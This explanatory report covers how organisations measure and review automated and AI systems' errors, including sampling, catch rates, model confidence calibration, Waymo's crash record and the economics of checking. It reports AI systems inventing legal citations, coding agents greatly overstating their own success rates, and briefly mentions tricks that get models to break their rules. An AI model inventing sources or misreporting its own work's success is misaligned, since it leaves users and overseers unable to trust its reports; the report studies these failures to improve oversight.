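# Checking the work of automated systems: review, feedback and trust based on track record

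## How people's work is checked, and why machine errors differ

Organisations ordinarily deal with human error by having someone other than the author check the work, send back what is wrong and, over time, give more reliable people more freedom. They now apply the same methods to automated systems, meaning software that produces work or decisions a person would otherwise produce. These systems range from programs that follow fixed rules, such as payroll software, to AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little instruction in between. But organisations developed these methods for people, and some of the methods depend on facts about people that may not be true of software.

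Suppose a junior lawyer drafts a brief and a partner reviews it for errors before it goes to the judge. The partner knows roughly where to look. The junior has never worked on maritime insurance, so the partner reads that part slowly. The junior has also written "not sure this is still good law" beside one citation, so the partner looks it up, then reads the rest quickly. The partner finds two mistakes and explains them to the junior, who does not repeat them, and the next brief takes less time to review.

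Now an AI agent drafts the same brief. The maritime section reads as smoothly as the rest, and there are no notes in the margin. In a passage that the partner would normally skim, one citation has a plausible name, a court and a year, but the case does not exist. Such inventions are usually called hallucinations, and lawyers have submitted many of them to courts. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of the resulting decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, and heise's *AI hallucinations in court* reported more than 1,300 by April 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database leaves out mere allegations and, with a few exceptions, covers only cases where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented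 material. The database doesn't count all filings, so it cannot show how often review fails, but it does show that review has failed many times on an error that a minute's search would expose. Some courts now explicitly require that search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new court rule under which filers must verify that their authorities exist.

### What checking does

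The partner's review stopped errors, taught the person who made them, and showed who could be trusted with which work. Older institutions combine these functions in different proportions.

A surgical count serves almost entirely to stop errors. The team counts the instruments and looks for any that are missing before closing the patient. Double-entry bookkeeping also stops errors. The bookkeeper records each transaction as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so an amount entered on only one side makes the totals disagree, though a wrong amount entered on both sides gets through. Copy-editing does more teaching, because the marked pages go back to the author, who tends to stop making a mistake after seeing it corrected repeatedly. An appeal court stops errors by overturning judgments, teaches lower courts by publishing reasons they follow, and leaves a record of reversals that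 others can use to assess the judge.

Feedback is information about an error that goes back to the person or system that made it, so that the error is not repeated. A track record is a count of right and wrong results on known kinds of task under known conditions. A deployer, the organisation that uses an automated system, can easily end up with neither if its staff fix the software's mistakes one at a time without reporting them back or counting them.

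### The basic quantities

Suppose an agent enters 1,000 invoices into a company's accounts, a clerk reviews every entry, and an auditor later works out what each entry should have been. The figures are invented.

| | Clerk accepts | Clerk rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Wrong entries | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, here 40 of 50, or 80%. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects or makes worse. The clerk raised 19 false alarms, nearly a third of the entries sent back. After review, 10 of the 941 accepted entries are still wrong, about 1.1%.

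The auditor's answers are the ground truth, the answers accepted as correct when work is scored. Without them, the company would see only the 59 rejections. It could not tell whether the agent was good or the clerk was inattentive, because either would result in few rejections.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the task at hand warrants. That reliability can vary between kinds of task. Suppose 800 of the invoices are domestic and contain 10 errors, while 200 are in foreign currencies and contain 40. The error rates are 1.25% and 20%, so a clerk who gives both kinds the same attention trusts the agent too little on domestic invoices and too much on foreign-currency ones.

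### What the methods assume about people

That last step works only if errors gather somewhere the clerk can find. With people they usually do, and this is one of several assumptions that checking takes for granted:

- Errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. A manager who knows that a bookkeeper is new to foreign currencies can check those entries and skim the others.
- People often signal doubt. They ask a colleague, leave a gap or write "please check", and in doing so take over part of the reviewer's job.
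- They tire predictably, so shifts and breaks help.
- They learn from correction. An hour of a reviewer's time pays off in later work as well as in the work under review.
- They care about consequences, including what a bad reputation would cost them.
- One person's error stays one person's. If a clerk misreads a tax rule, the clerk at the next desk probably has not, which is why a second pair of eyes is worth paying for.

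These patterns hold often enough that a reviewer can find much of what is wrong by reading a tenth of the work closely, though some people don't fit two or three of them.

### The case that machine errors are different

The best-known version of the argument that software breaks these assumptions comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, make many mistakes, but that these differ from human mistakes more in their weirdness than in their number or severity. Schneier and Sanders say the errors come at seemingly random times and are spread fairly evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. They also say a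 model expresses as much confidence when it is wrong as when it is right. They conclude that a business user who has seen a model reason well about what makes a product profitable still can't be sure it won't get wrong what money is.

Schneier and Sanders concede that some machine errors resemble human ones. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change a person's answer to a poll. Models lean towards familiar answers, much as people choose whatever comes to mind first, and some lose track of the middle of a long document. Several of the tricks that get models to break their rules also work on people, such as claiming to be someone else, although others, such as spelling out a forbidden request in pictures made of typed characters, would fool no human. Some safeguards designed for people therefore also work for machines. They also want new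 safeguards suited to machines, such as asking the same question many times in different words and combining the answers, which people would not tolerate.

They cover the rest of the list in less detail. Fatigue affects reviewers but not the software they review. A correction is often lost when the conversation ends, an AI agent has no career to lose, and many copies of one system can all make the same mistake. The two main claims are the ones researchers have since measured.

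### Do errors fall at random?

A language model's errors can be partly predicted from the demands of the questions it is given. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using 16,108 questions and 15 language models. They had a language model score how much each question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and several fields of knowledge. They then trained a simple statistical predictor for each model on these scores and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor told them apart about 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 81% on kinds of task absent from the training data and 75% on entirely new test collections.

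That is strong evidence that errors are not spread randomly across subjects. However, the most advanced model tested was OpenAI's o1, which is several generations old, and its figure on new collections was only 71%. A newer paper, *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. The five openly available models it tested missed 57.4% of the specialist questions they attempted and 34.0% of the general ones. This resembles the human pattern of failing at the edge of one's knowledge, although about half of the specialist questions came from a collection that targets popular misconceptions.

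Machine errors cluster, but they may not cluster where a human reviewer would look. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, while 58% of the questions included an image. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

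The −0.64 probably overstates the mismatch, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) did not filter its Dutch word puzzles this way, and models generally did better on those where more people agreed on the answer. The match was still loose, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that none of three human solvers had managed. Model errors also cluster in ways a reviewer would be unlikely to expect. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models kept missing easy words with doubled consonants, such as "momma". *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quizzes, found that model accuracy fell sharply when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while human accuracy barely changed.

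Schneier and Sanders look closer to right when the comparison is between very similar questions. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in families of four close variants. A person who fails one calculus problem will probably fail the next, but a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one troublesome variant. The failures were not purely random, since different models often failed the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and the other three caused hardly any trouble, yet a reviewer could not have picked out the difficult one by eye.

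Models' results also vary between attempts at the same question. Roughly half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions that they failed every time, and half from questions that they sometimes got right. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran each question at least 30 times on somewhat older models and found that the share of error that varies from run to run grows as a model reasons longer or takes more actions. So when an AI agent does a long job, one successful run is weak evidence that it will succeed again, even on the identical task.

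Machine errors are therefore not random across subjects and kinds of task, though they are partly random across single items and single runs. A deployer that counts errors by kind of task should expect to find clusters. A reviewer who looks for errors in the tasks that feel difficult will find some of these clusters and miss others.

### Does confidence give errors away?

How well a model's answers reflect its limits depends heavily on how it is asked. When researchers ask for a numerical confidence, the answers are somewhat informative. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) collected stated probabilities from 11 models and found an average confidence of 88% against 79% correct. The models were overconfident, but higher confidence went with higher accuracy. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions. When the task was to guess a person's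 age at death to within a year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. For guesses to within twenty years, confidence was 80.5% and accuracy was 92.0%. Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s.

The better models may already match a person at judging how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105, though one volunteer is a weak basis for comparison. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and saying "25%" each time.

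Most users never ask a model to state its confidence as a number, though. They read its prose, which says little about whether an answer is right. Sadi and colleagues counted the hedges that models produced unprompted, such as "I think" or "might". Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a real difference but too small to reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Hedging also varies by maker. Kelly and colleagues found it in 39% of the failures they examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They did not label correct answers, so the 39% could mean that Anthropic's models are better at recognizing when they may be wrong, or that they hedge more in general.

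The evidence on AI agents is more discouraging, and it supports Schneier and Sanders. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 substantial software repairs, then asked the same underlying models to inspect each result and estimate the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
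| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were nearly the same for repairs that worked and repairs that failed, so a deployer could not correct the overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount. In one case, a model put the chance of success at 45% before any code existed and named the correct risk, then raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch that turned out to fail. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives somewhat more hopeful results. Its agents also overestimated their success, but their scores had some use for ranking cases by risk. The three models in the table date from late 2025, and their successors succeed more often. A deployer would have to measure on its own tasks whether the newer models also judge their own work more accurately.

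Reviewers of machine work should therefore give little weight to its tone. On short questions, it is worth asking the system for a probability, provided that someone compares its probabilities with results before anyone relies on them. On long tasks, an agent's report that it succeeded is almost no evidence that it did.

### The order of work

A manager checking a person's work can often start from impressions and correct them along the way. Impressions of where an automated system's errors lie and how sure it seems are both poor guides, so the deployer has to start by measuring the error rate for each kind of task against a ground truth. The error rate and the harm an error would do determine how much of the output to check. Review needs a known catch rate, reviewers who stay attentive when nearly everything they see is correct, and perhaps other software to share the work. The deployer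 then uses the errors found in review to make lasting changes to the system. Only after these steps is there a track record that people can base their trust on and that the deployer can use to write rules for giving the system more autonomy or taking it away. The deployer then has to watch for the point at which the record no longer predicts how the system will perform, and to settle who is responsible for the errors that review misses.

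## Measuring how often an automated system is wrong

To measure an error rate, a deployer decides what counts as an error, chooses a unit to count, draws a random sample of outputs, establishes the right answer for each one, scores the sample and reports the result as a range. The arithmetic takes a few minutes. Mistakes are more common in the earlier steps, which look routine.

### Deciding what to count

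A system's measured error rate can differ severalfold depending on what counts as an error. US regulators used to require companies with driverless cars to report almost any physical contact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read 736 of these reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Counting every reported contact therefore gives a crash rate more than four times as high as counting only those 22%.

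The deployer should define what counts as an error before anyone looks at the outputs, and the definition should include grades of severity. In the invoice example, a wrong cost code might be minor, a wrong amount serious, and a payment to a fraudster severe. Each grade needs its own error rate because, in an overall rate, a payment to a fraudster counts the same as a wrong cost code.

An error rate also depends on the unit being counted. If an AI agent gets one step in 100 wrong, and its errors are independent, about 18% of its 20-step tasks will contain an error. A customer who receives finished tasks cares about the 18%. Error rates should be compared in the same unit. The robotaxi company Waymo gives an example from American police data for 2022, which cover 5.9 million crashes and 10.5 million crashed vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet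 counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

### Drawing the sample

In a random sample, every output, including those nobody complained about, has a known chance of selection. To draw one, the deployer needs a complete log of outputs and a random number generator. It should also fix the sample size in advance, because a team that keeps sampling until the result looks acceptable will tend to underestimate the error rate.

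When a system handles different kinds of task, it is useful to sample each kind separately and weight each error rate by that kind's share of the work. Suppose the company checks 150 domestic and 150 foreign-currency invoices and finds 2 and 30 errors respectively. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 10.7%, which is too high because four in five of the company's invoices are domestic. Weighting the two rates by their actual shares gives 5.1%, close to the true 5%.

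The sampled outputs also have to be reasonably independent. Three hundred invoices on one supplier's template are closer to one test than to 300. The sample should consist of separate runs on varied tasks, because an agent can fail at a task it has already done correctly. Factories have judged batches from random samples since the 1920s and have formal rules for inspecting more or less as results come in, but few AI agents do work as uniform as that of a production line making the same part all day.

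### Finding the right answers

An expert can redo each sampled task without seeing the system's answer. This is expensive, and it can count the expert's mistakes as the system's, a problem that grows as systems improve. Suppose the expert is wrong on 3% of tasks and the system on 2%, and they rarely make the same mistake. They will disagree on almost 5% of tasks, mostly because the expert is wrong. If the deployer treats the expert's answers as correct, the system's measured error rate will be more than double its real one.

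Later outcomes, such as a supplier disputing a payment or a court finding that a cited case does not exist, avoid that problem. But many errors have no visible outcome. Waymo cites a government estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Outcomes can also arrive after the deployer has replaced the system. Some decisions prevent the outcome from being observed at all, as when a lender turns down applicants and never learns whether they would have repaid.

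A third source of ground truth is agreement between experts. Teoh and colleagues classified a crash report when two of the three authors agreed, and discussed the rest. They then checked the reports for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the others, so the judgments were informative but rough. Experts agree less easily on questions of interpretation. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 24 systems that automate scientific research, and their second coder agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what its makers had released.

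Relying on expert agreement can also make the system look more accurate than it is. Two experts who learned the same outdated tax rule will agree on the wrong answer. If a team drops the cases its experts disagree on, it is probably dropping the hardest cases, where the system does worst.

For most office work, a sensible compromise is to have one expert redo the sample and a second review every case where the first expert and the system disagree, plus a random share of the cases where they agree. If the second expert reviewed only the disagreements, any mistake that the first expert and the system both make would go unnoticed.

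### From a count to a range

Suppose the expert finds 15 errors in 300 randomly chosen invoices. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but another 300 invoices might easily have contained 10 or 20 errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 8%, and the method used to calculate it captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. A manager who won't accept an error rate above 6% doesn't yet know whether this system passes.

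People most often misread a result of zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one output is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 300 independent outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%

If a system produces *n* outputs with no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three", and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A busy manager might check about 30 outputs before approving a new tool, but even if all 30 are correct, this can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs with no errors.

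### When the scorer misses errors

The rule assumes that the scorer notices every error. If the scorer catches only 60% of errors, 300 outputs provide as much evidence as 180 perfectly scored ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 3/180, or about 1.7%. If the scorer catches only 40%, the bound rises to 2.5%. A clean result from a careless scorer may therefore be very weak evidence, and the result alone doesn't show whether the scorer was careless.

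False alarms push the other way, and when errors are rare they can swamp the count. Take a system with a true error rate of 1% and a scorer who catches 60% of errors but also marks 2% of correct outputs as wrong. The scorer will report an error rate of about 2.6%, and more than three quarters of those "errors" will be correct outputs. If the deployer knows both of the scorer's rates, it can work backwards:

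true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (2.58 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 1%, which matches the true error rate. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 2.5%, the true error rate would be close to 0.1%. Checking every supposed error a second time is usually a better use of time than applying a formula.

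That second look doesn't catch errors the scorer missed, so the deployer still needs to know what share of errors the scorer catches. The deployer can estimate this by planting known errors in the sample or by having two people score the same outputs separately.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. B caught 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B is equally likely to catch any error, whether or not A caught it, then B's 24 should be about 60% of all the errors, which makes the total about 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

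The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch, and its estimate can be far too low when they aren't. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and two reviewers each catch 40 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. By chance alone, we would expect both reviewers to catch the same 32 obvious errors and 2 subtle ones, for an overlap of 34. The formula then gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors. The reviewers have found 66 between them, so they conclude that about 8 remain, when 34 actually remain.

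This is likely to happen with language models, because an invented citation that looks real to one lawyer will probably look real to another. It also happens if the reviewers talk to each other while they work, or if both are copies of the same software. All of these make the estimate too low, so a deployer should normally treat it as a minimum. The estimate can also be too high, if one reviewer concentrates on the law and the other on the figures, or if their lists include false alarms, which reviewers seldom share. If the reviewers have only two or three errors in common, the estimate is very unreliable.

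### Records made only from suspicious outputs

Most organisations already have records of cases that someone reviewed because they seemed doubtful, but these records alone don't show how often the system is wrong overall. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs in a month and flags 500 of them as uncertain. Staff review those 500 and find 100 errors. The error rate among the flagged outputs is 20%, but the rate across all outputs is unknown because nobody checked the other 9,500. Dividing the 100 errors by all 10,000 outputs gives 1%, which is correct only if the unchecked outputs contained no errors.

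The company can estimate the error rate among the 9,500 unflagged outputs by checking a random 300 of them. If 6 are wrong, the estimated rate is 2%, which implies about 190 errors that nobody flagged and an overall error rate of 2.9%. Because the sample is small, the actual number of unflagged errors could be anywhere from about 70 to about 410. Still, the result suggests that the review process probably misses more errors than it finds, which the company could not have learned from more review of flagged cases, however careful.

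Complaints and incident reports have the same bias, which can distort comparisons between machines and people. A driverless car's sensors record every scrape, while a human driver who dents a bumper may not report it. Without adjustment, a difference between the two sets of reports partly reflects how completely accidents are reported.

### Failures too rare for a sample

For severe failures, the rule of three requires very large samples. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the distance self-driving cars would need to cover in *Driving to safety*. The version published by the research organisation RAND uses the 2013 death rate on American roads as its benchmark, which was 32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 3 / (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a single death to show with 95% confidence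 that its death rate is no higher. This would take a test fleet of 100 cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

Less severe outcomes are much easier to measure. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the same calculation for injuries needs only about 4 million miles. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

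Suppose a deployer can tolerate an office system paying a fraudster once in 100,000 invoices. To check this, the deployer needs 300,000 invoices without such a payment, all handled by a system that stays the same throughout. Few deployers will ever have such a record. They can measure milder errors instead, but only by assuming that a system with few mild errors also has few severe ones. That assumption is often reasonable for people, but machine errors can cluster in places a person would not expect. Deployers should therefore test the assumption where they can and separately limit the harm any one output can do.

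### The Waymo record

Waymo is the best available example of an automated system with a public record this large. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. In data released in September 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

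The company counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its human benchmark comes from police records in the same counties, excluding freeways. In that benchmark, the company gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it raises the count of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

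The 95% reduction is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a standard interval puts the reduction at 85% or more. The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in three cities because it had no serious crashes there, but the rule of three shows that those zeros are not equally strong evidence.

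| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Human serious crashes per million miles | Highest Waymo rate consistent with zero crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The zero in Los Angeles is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, but in Atlanta the cars could be worse and still have a zero. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report, so a zero can still change.

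For a long time, the obvious objection to Waymo's safety record was that the company had assessed it itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defended the record but quoted an expert who conceded that it would be more credible from someone else, adding that "no one else has picked up the baton". Teoh and colleagues have since analysed about 50 million miles driven up to the end of 2024, in a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They found 64 crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

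| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

The two reductions almost match, although the rates behind them differ by more than a factor of two. One study's definition was stricter than the other's, but each study applied nearly the same definition to both sides of its comparison. The choice of benchmark matters more in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, partly because they used the whole urban area and did not add unreported crashes. The reduction is 90% by one method and about 76% by the other. The direction is well established, but the exact size depends on choices on which reasonable researchers differ.

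Some critics point out that many of the cars are empty, so there is nobody inside who could be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. This probably explains a little of the difference in injuries. It can't explain most of it, because Waymo's crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened are also down by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seat.

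The choice of comparison group matters more. The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, and, as Teoh and colleagues point out, beating that average does not make a fleet safe. A report by the group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the finding as wrong. Waymo says that no public data support a comparison with professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes. There are so few serious crashes that reclassifying a handful could reverse the result of a comparison with a much safer group of drivers. The report is weak evidence that Waymo is worse than professional drivers, but nobody has shown that it is better.

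Both sides largely agree that there is too little data on deaths to compare autonomous vehicles with human drivers. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers that we don't know. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the engineer Philip Koopman says that nobody has enough data on fatalities and that Waymo will need a billion miles. Waymo also says that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Koopman's figure is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's calculations, which imply that a fleet could have up to five deaths in a billion miles and still show that its fatality rate was no worse than the human rate in 2013.

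Counting the deaths also requires defining which ones to include. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A fair comparison with the human benchmark has to include this death, even though few people would blame the Waymo, because the benchmark includes every road death regardless of fault.

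Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so even this much analysis is impossible for them. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry therefore has no common measure for safety claims. Teoh and colleagues read every crash report by hand, which they say will become unworkable as fleets grow.

Waymo's published comparisons also leave out freeways, where it has too few miles to report. In July 2026 the company told the regulator that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On November 17, California ordered the cars off its freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had recalled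 all 4,488 of its vehicles, because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. None of this contradicts the results from the 271 million miles, which were a sample of driving on city streets.

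## Deciding how much of the work to check

A check is worth making when it saves more than it costs. It saves something only if the output is wrong, the reviewer notices, and stopping the error avoids a loss. The expected saving is therefore the error rate times the catch rate times the loss avoided. The costs are the reviewer's time and the trouble caused by false alarms. A check pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h*

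Here *p* is the error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss avoided by stopping an error, minus the cost of fixing it, and *k* is the cost of the check. The reviewer wrongly rejects a share *f* of correct outputs, and each false alarm costs *h*.

Suppose a system gets 2% of invoices wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error caught saves €500. Checking an invoice saves €6 on average, so a check that costs €4 is worthwhile. If the reviewer also rejects 2% of correct invoices, and each of these costs €20 to sort out, false alarms add about €0.39 to the cost of a check. But if the system's error rate falls to 0.5%, the same check saves €1.50 and is no longer worth its cost. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.5%.

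Applying the rule to an average can give the wrong answer. The company in the earlier invoice example had an overall error rate of 5%. At that rate, each check saves €15 on average, so under the rule the company would check every invoice. But its domestic invoices had an error rate of only 1.25%, so checking one saves €3.75 on average and costs €4. Checking a foreign-currency invoice, with an error rate of 20%, saves €60 on average.

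Rare, severe errors can also change how much of the work is worth checking. Suppose that, besides the 0.5% of ordinary errors, one invoice in 5,000 sends €50,000 to a fraudster. If the reviewer catches 60% of these too, that adds €6 to the average value of each check, and checking every invoice is again worth the cost. But a failure that rare is very hard to measure, so the company may know least about the largest term in the calculation.

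### Why some random checking should continue

If a company stops checking altogether once the error rate falls to 0.5%, it won't know if the rate rises again, for example because the vendor updates the model or a supplier changes its invoices.

Suppose the company processes 10,000 invoices a month and checks a random 200. This costs €800 and recovers about €300 through the errors it catches, for a net cost of €500. At an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer will find three or more errors in only about 2% of months. If the rate jumps to 5%, the reviewer will find three or more about 94% of the time, and the company can go back to checking everything, which at that rate saves €110,000 a month after paying the reviewers. The random sample is therefore worth its cost if the chance of such a jump is above roughly 1 in 200 each month, even if the company would otherwise have noticed the problem a month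 later.

A smaller rise is harder to detect. If the rate goes back to 2%, the reviewer will find three or more errors in only about 43% of months, so the company should also add up its results over several months.

### Before or after the action

Checking work before an action can avoid the whole loss but delays the work, while checking afterwards avoids only the part of the loss that can still be undone. If the company can recover only 20% of a wrong payment after it leaves the bank, a late check in the first example is worth €1.20 instead of €6. An early check is then better even if holding up each payment costs an extra €1. But the bookkeeper can correct a wrong cost code at no extra cost until the books close, so it makes sense to check cost codes in a batch at the end of the month.

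The deployer can often make an action easier to reverse, for example by holding payments for a day, putting an agent's emails in a drafts folder or backing up every file the agent changes. These measures make late checks more useful and reduce the number of actions that need approval in advance.

If people check only the final result of an AI agent's long task, a mistake in an early step may already have spoiled all the later ones. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes that research agents stop for human review when they move from exploring ideas to testing them, when their confidence falls below a set level, when they have used a certain amount of computing time, and when their results look unusual. For an office agent, the obvious places to stop are just before it pays, sends, publishes or deletes something. The confidence trigger is probably the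 weakest of Mo's suggestions, since coding agents' confidence has been almost the same for repairs that worked and repairs that failed.

### Everything, a sample or the doubtful cases

Mo also suggests three levels of review. Software checks everything for consistency and format, people check random samples and flagged items, and high-stakes claims get a full human review. Checking random samples is mainly useful for measuring the error rate, while checking flagged items is a way to stop errors. A reviewer who checks a random 5% of outputs and catches 60% of the errors in them stops only 3% of all errors.

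In the earlier example, a system produced 10,000 outputs and flagged 500 as uncertain. The flagged outputs contained 100 errors, and a random sample suggested about 190 more among the rest. If the company can do only 500 checks, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will catch about 60 by checking the flagged outputs, but only about 9 by checking 500 outputs at random. About 2% of the unflagged outputs contained errors, so if each error costs €500 and each check costs €4, the company should check those outputs too if it has enough reviewers.

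When reviewers are scarce, each check takes time they could have spent on the best alternative check, so the company should rank cases by the expected saving per minute of review. It can also make checks quicker, for instance by putting the relevant page of a contract beside each claim about it. Making checks easier matters for the catch rate too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

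### Which cases to give to people

A deployer that flags cases by the system's confidence still has to decide how doubtful a case must be before a person sees it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides a method for yes-or-no decisions. The deployer first corrects *x*, the AI's probability that the answer is yes, against past results, so that, for example, 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are yes. The AI's accuracy on a case is then *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Next, the deployer measures *V*(*x*), the share of cases with the same *x* that people get right when they can see the AI's probability. The best policy is to automate a case if *V*(*x*) is lower than the AI's accuracy, and otherwise to give it to a person.

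Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they would overrule it only when they had good reason to. Automation is better for some cases only because people overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested how well people check facts with help from an AI. They paid 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each, taken from a database built on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but the people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain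 than when it was uncertain.

The team used these results to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tried them all on new participants.

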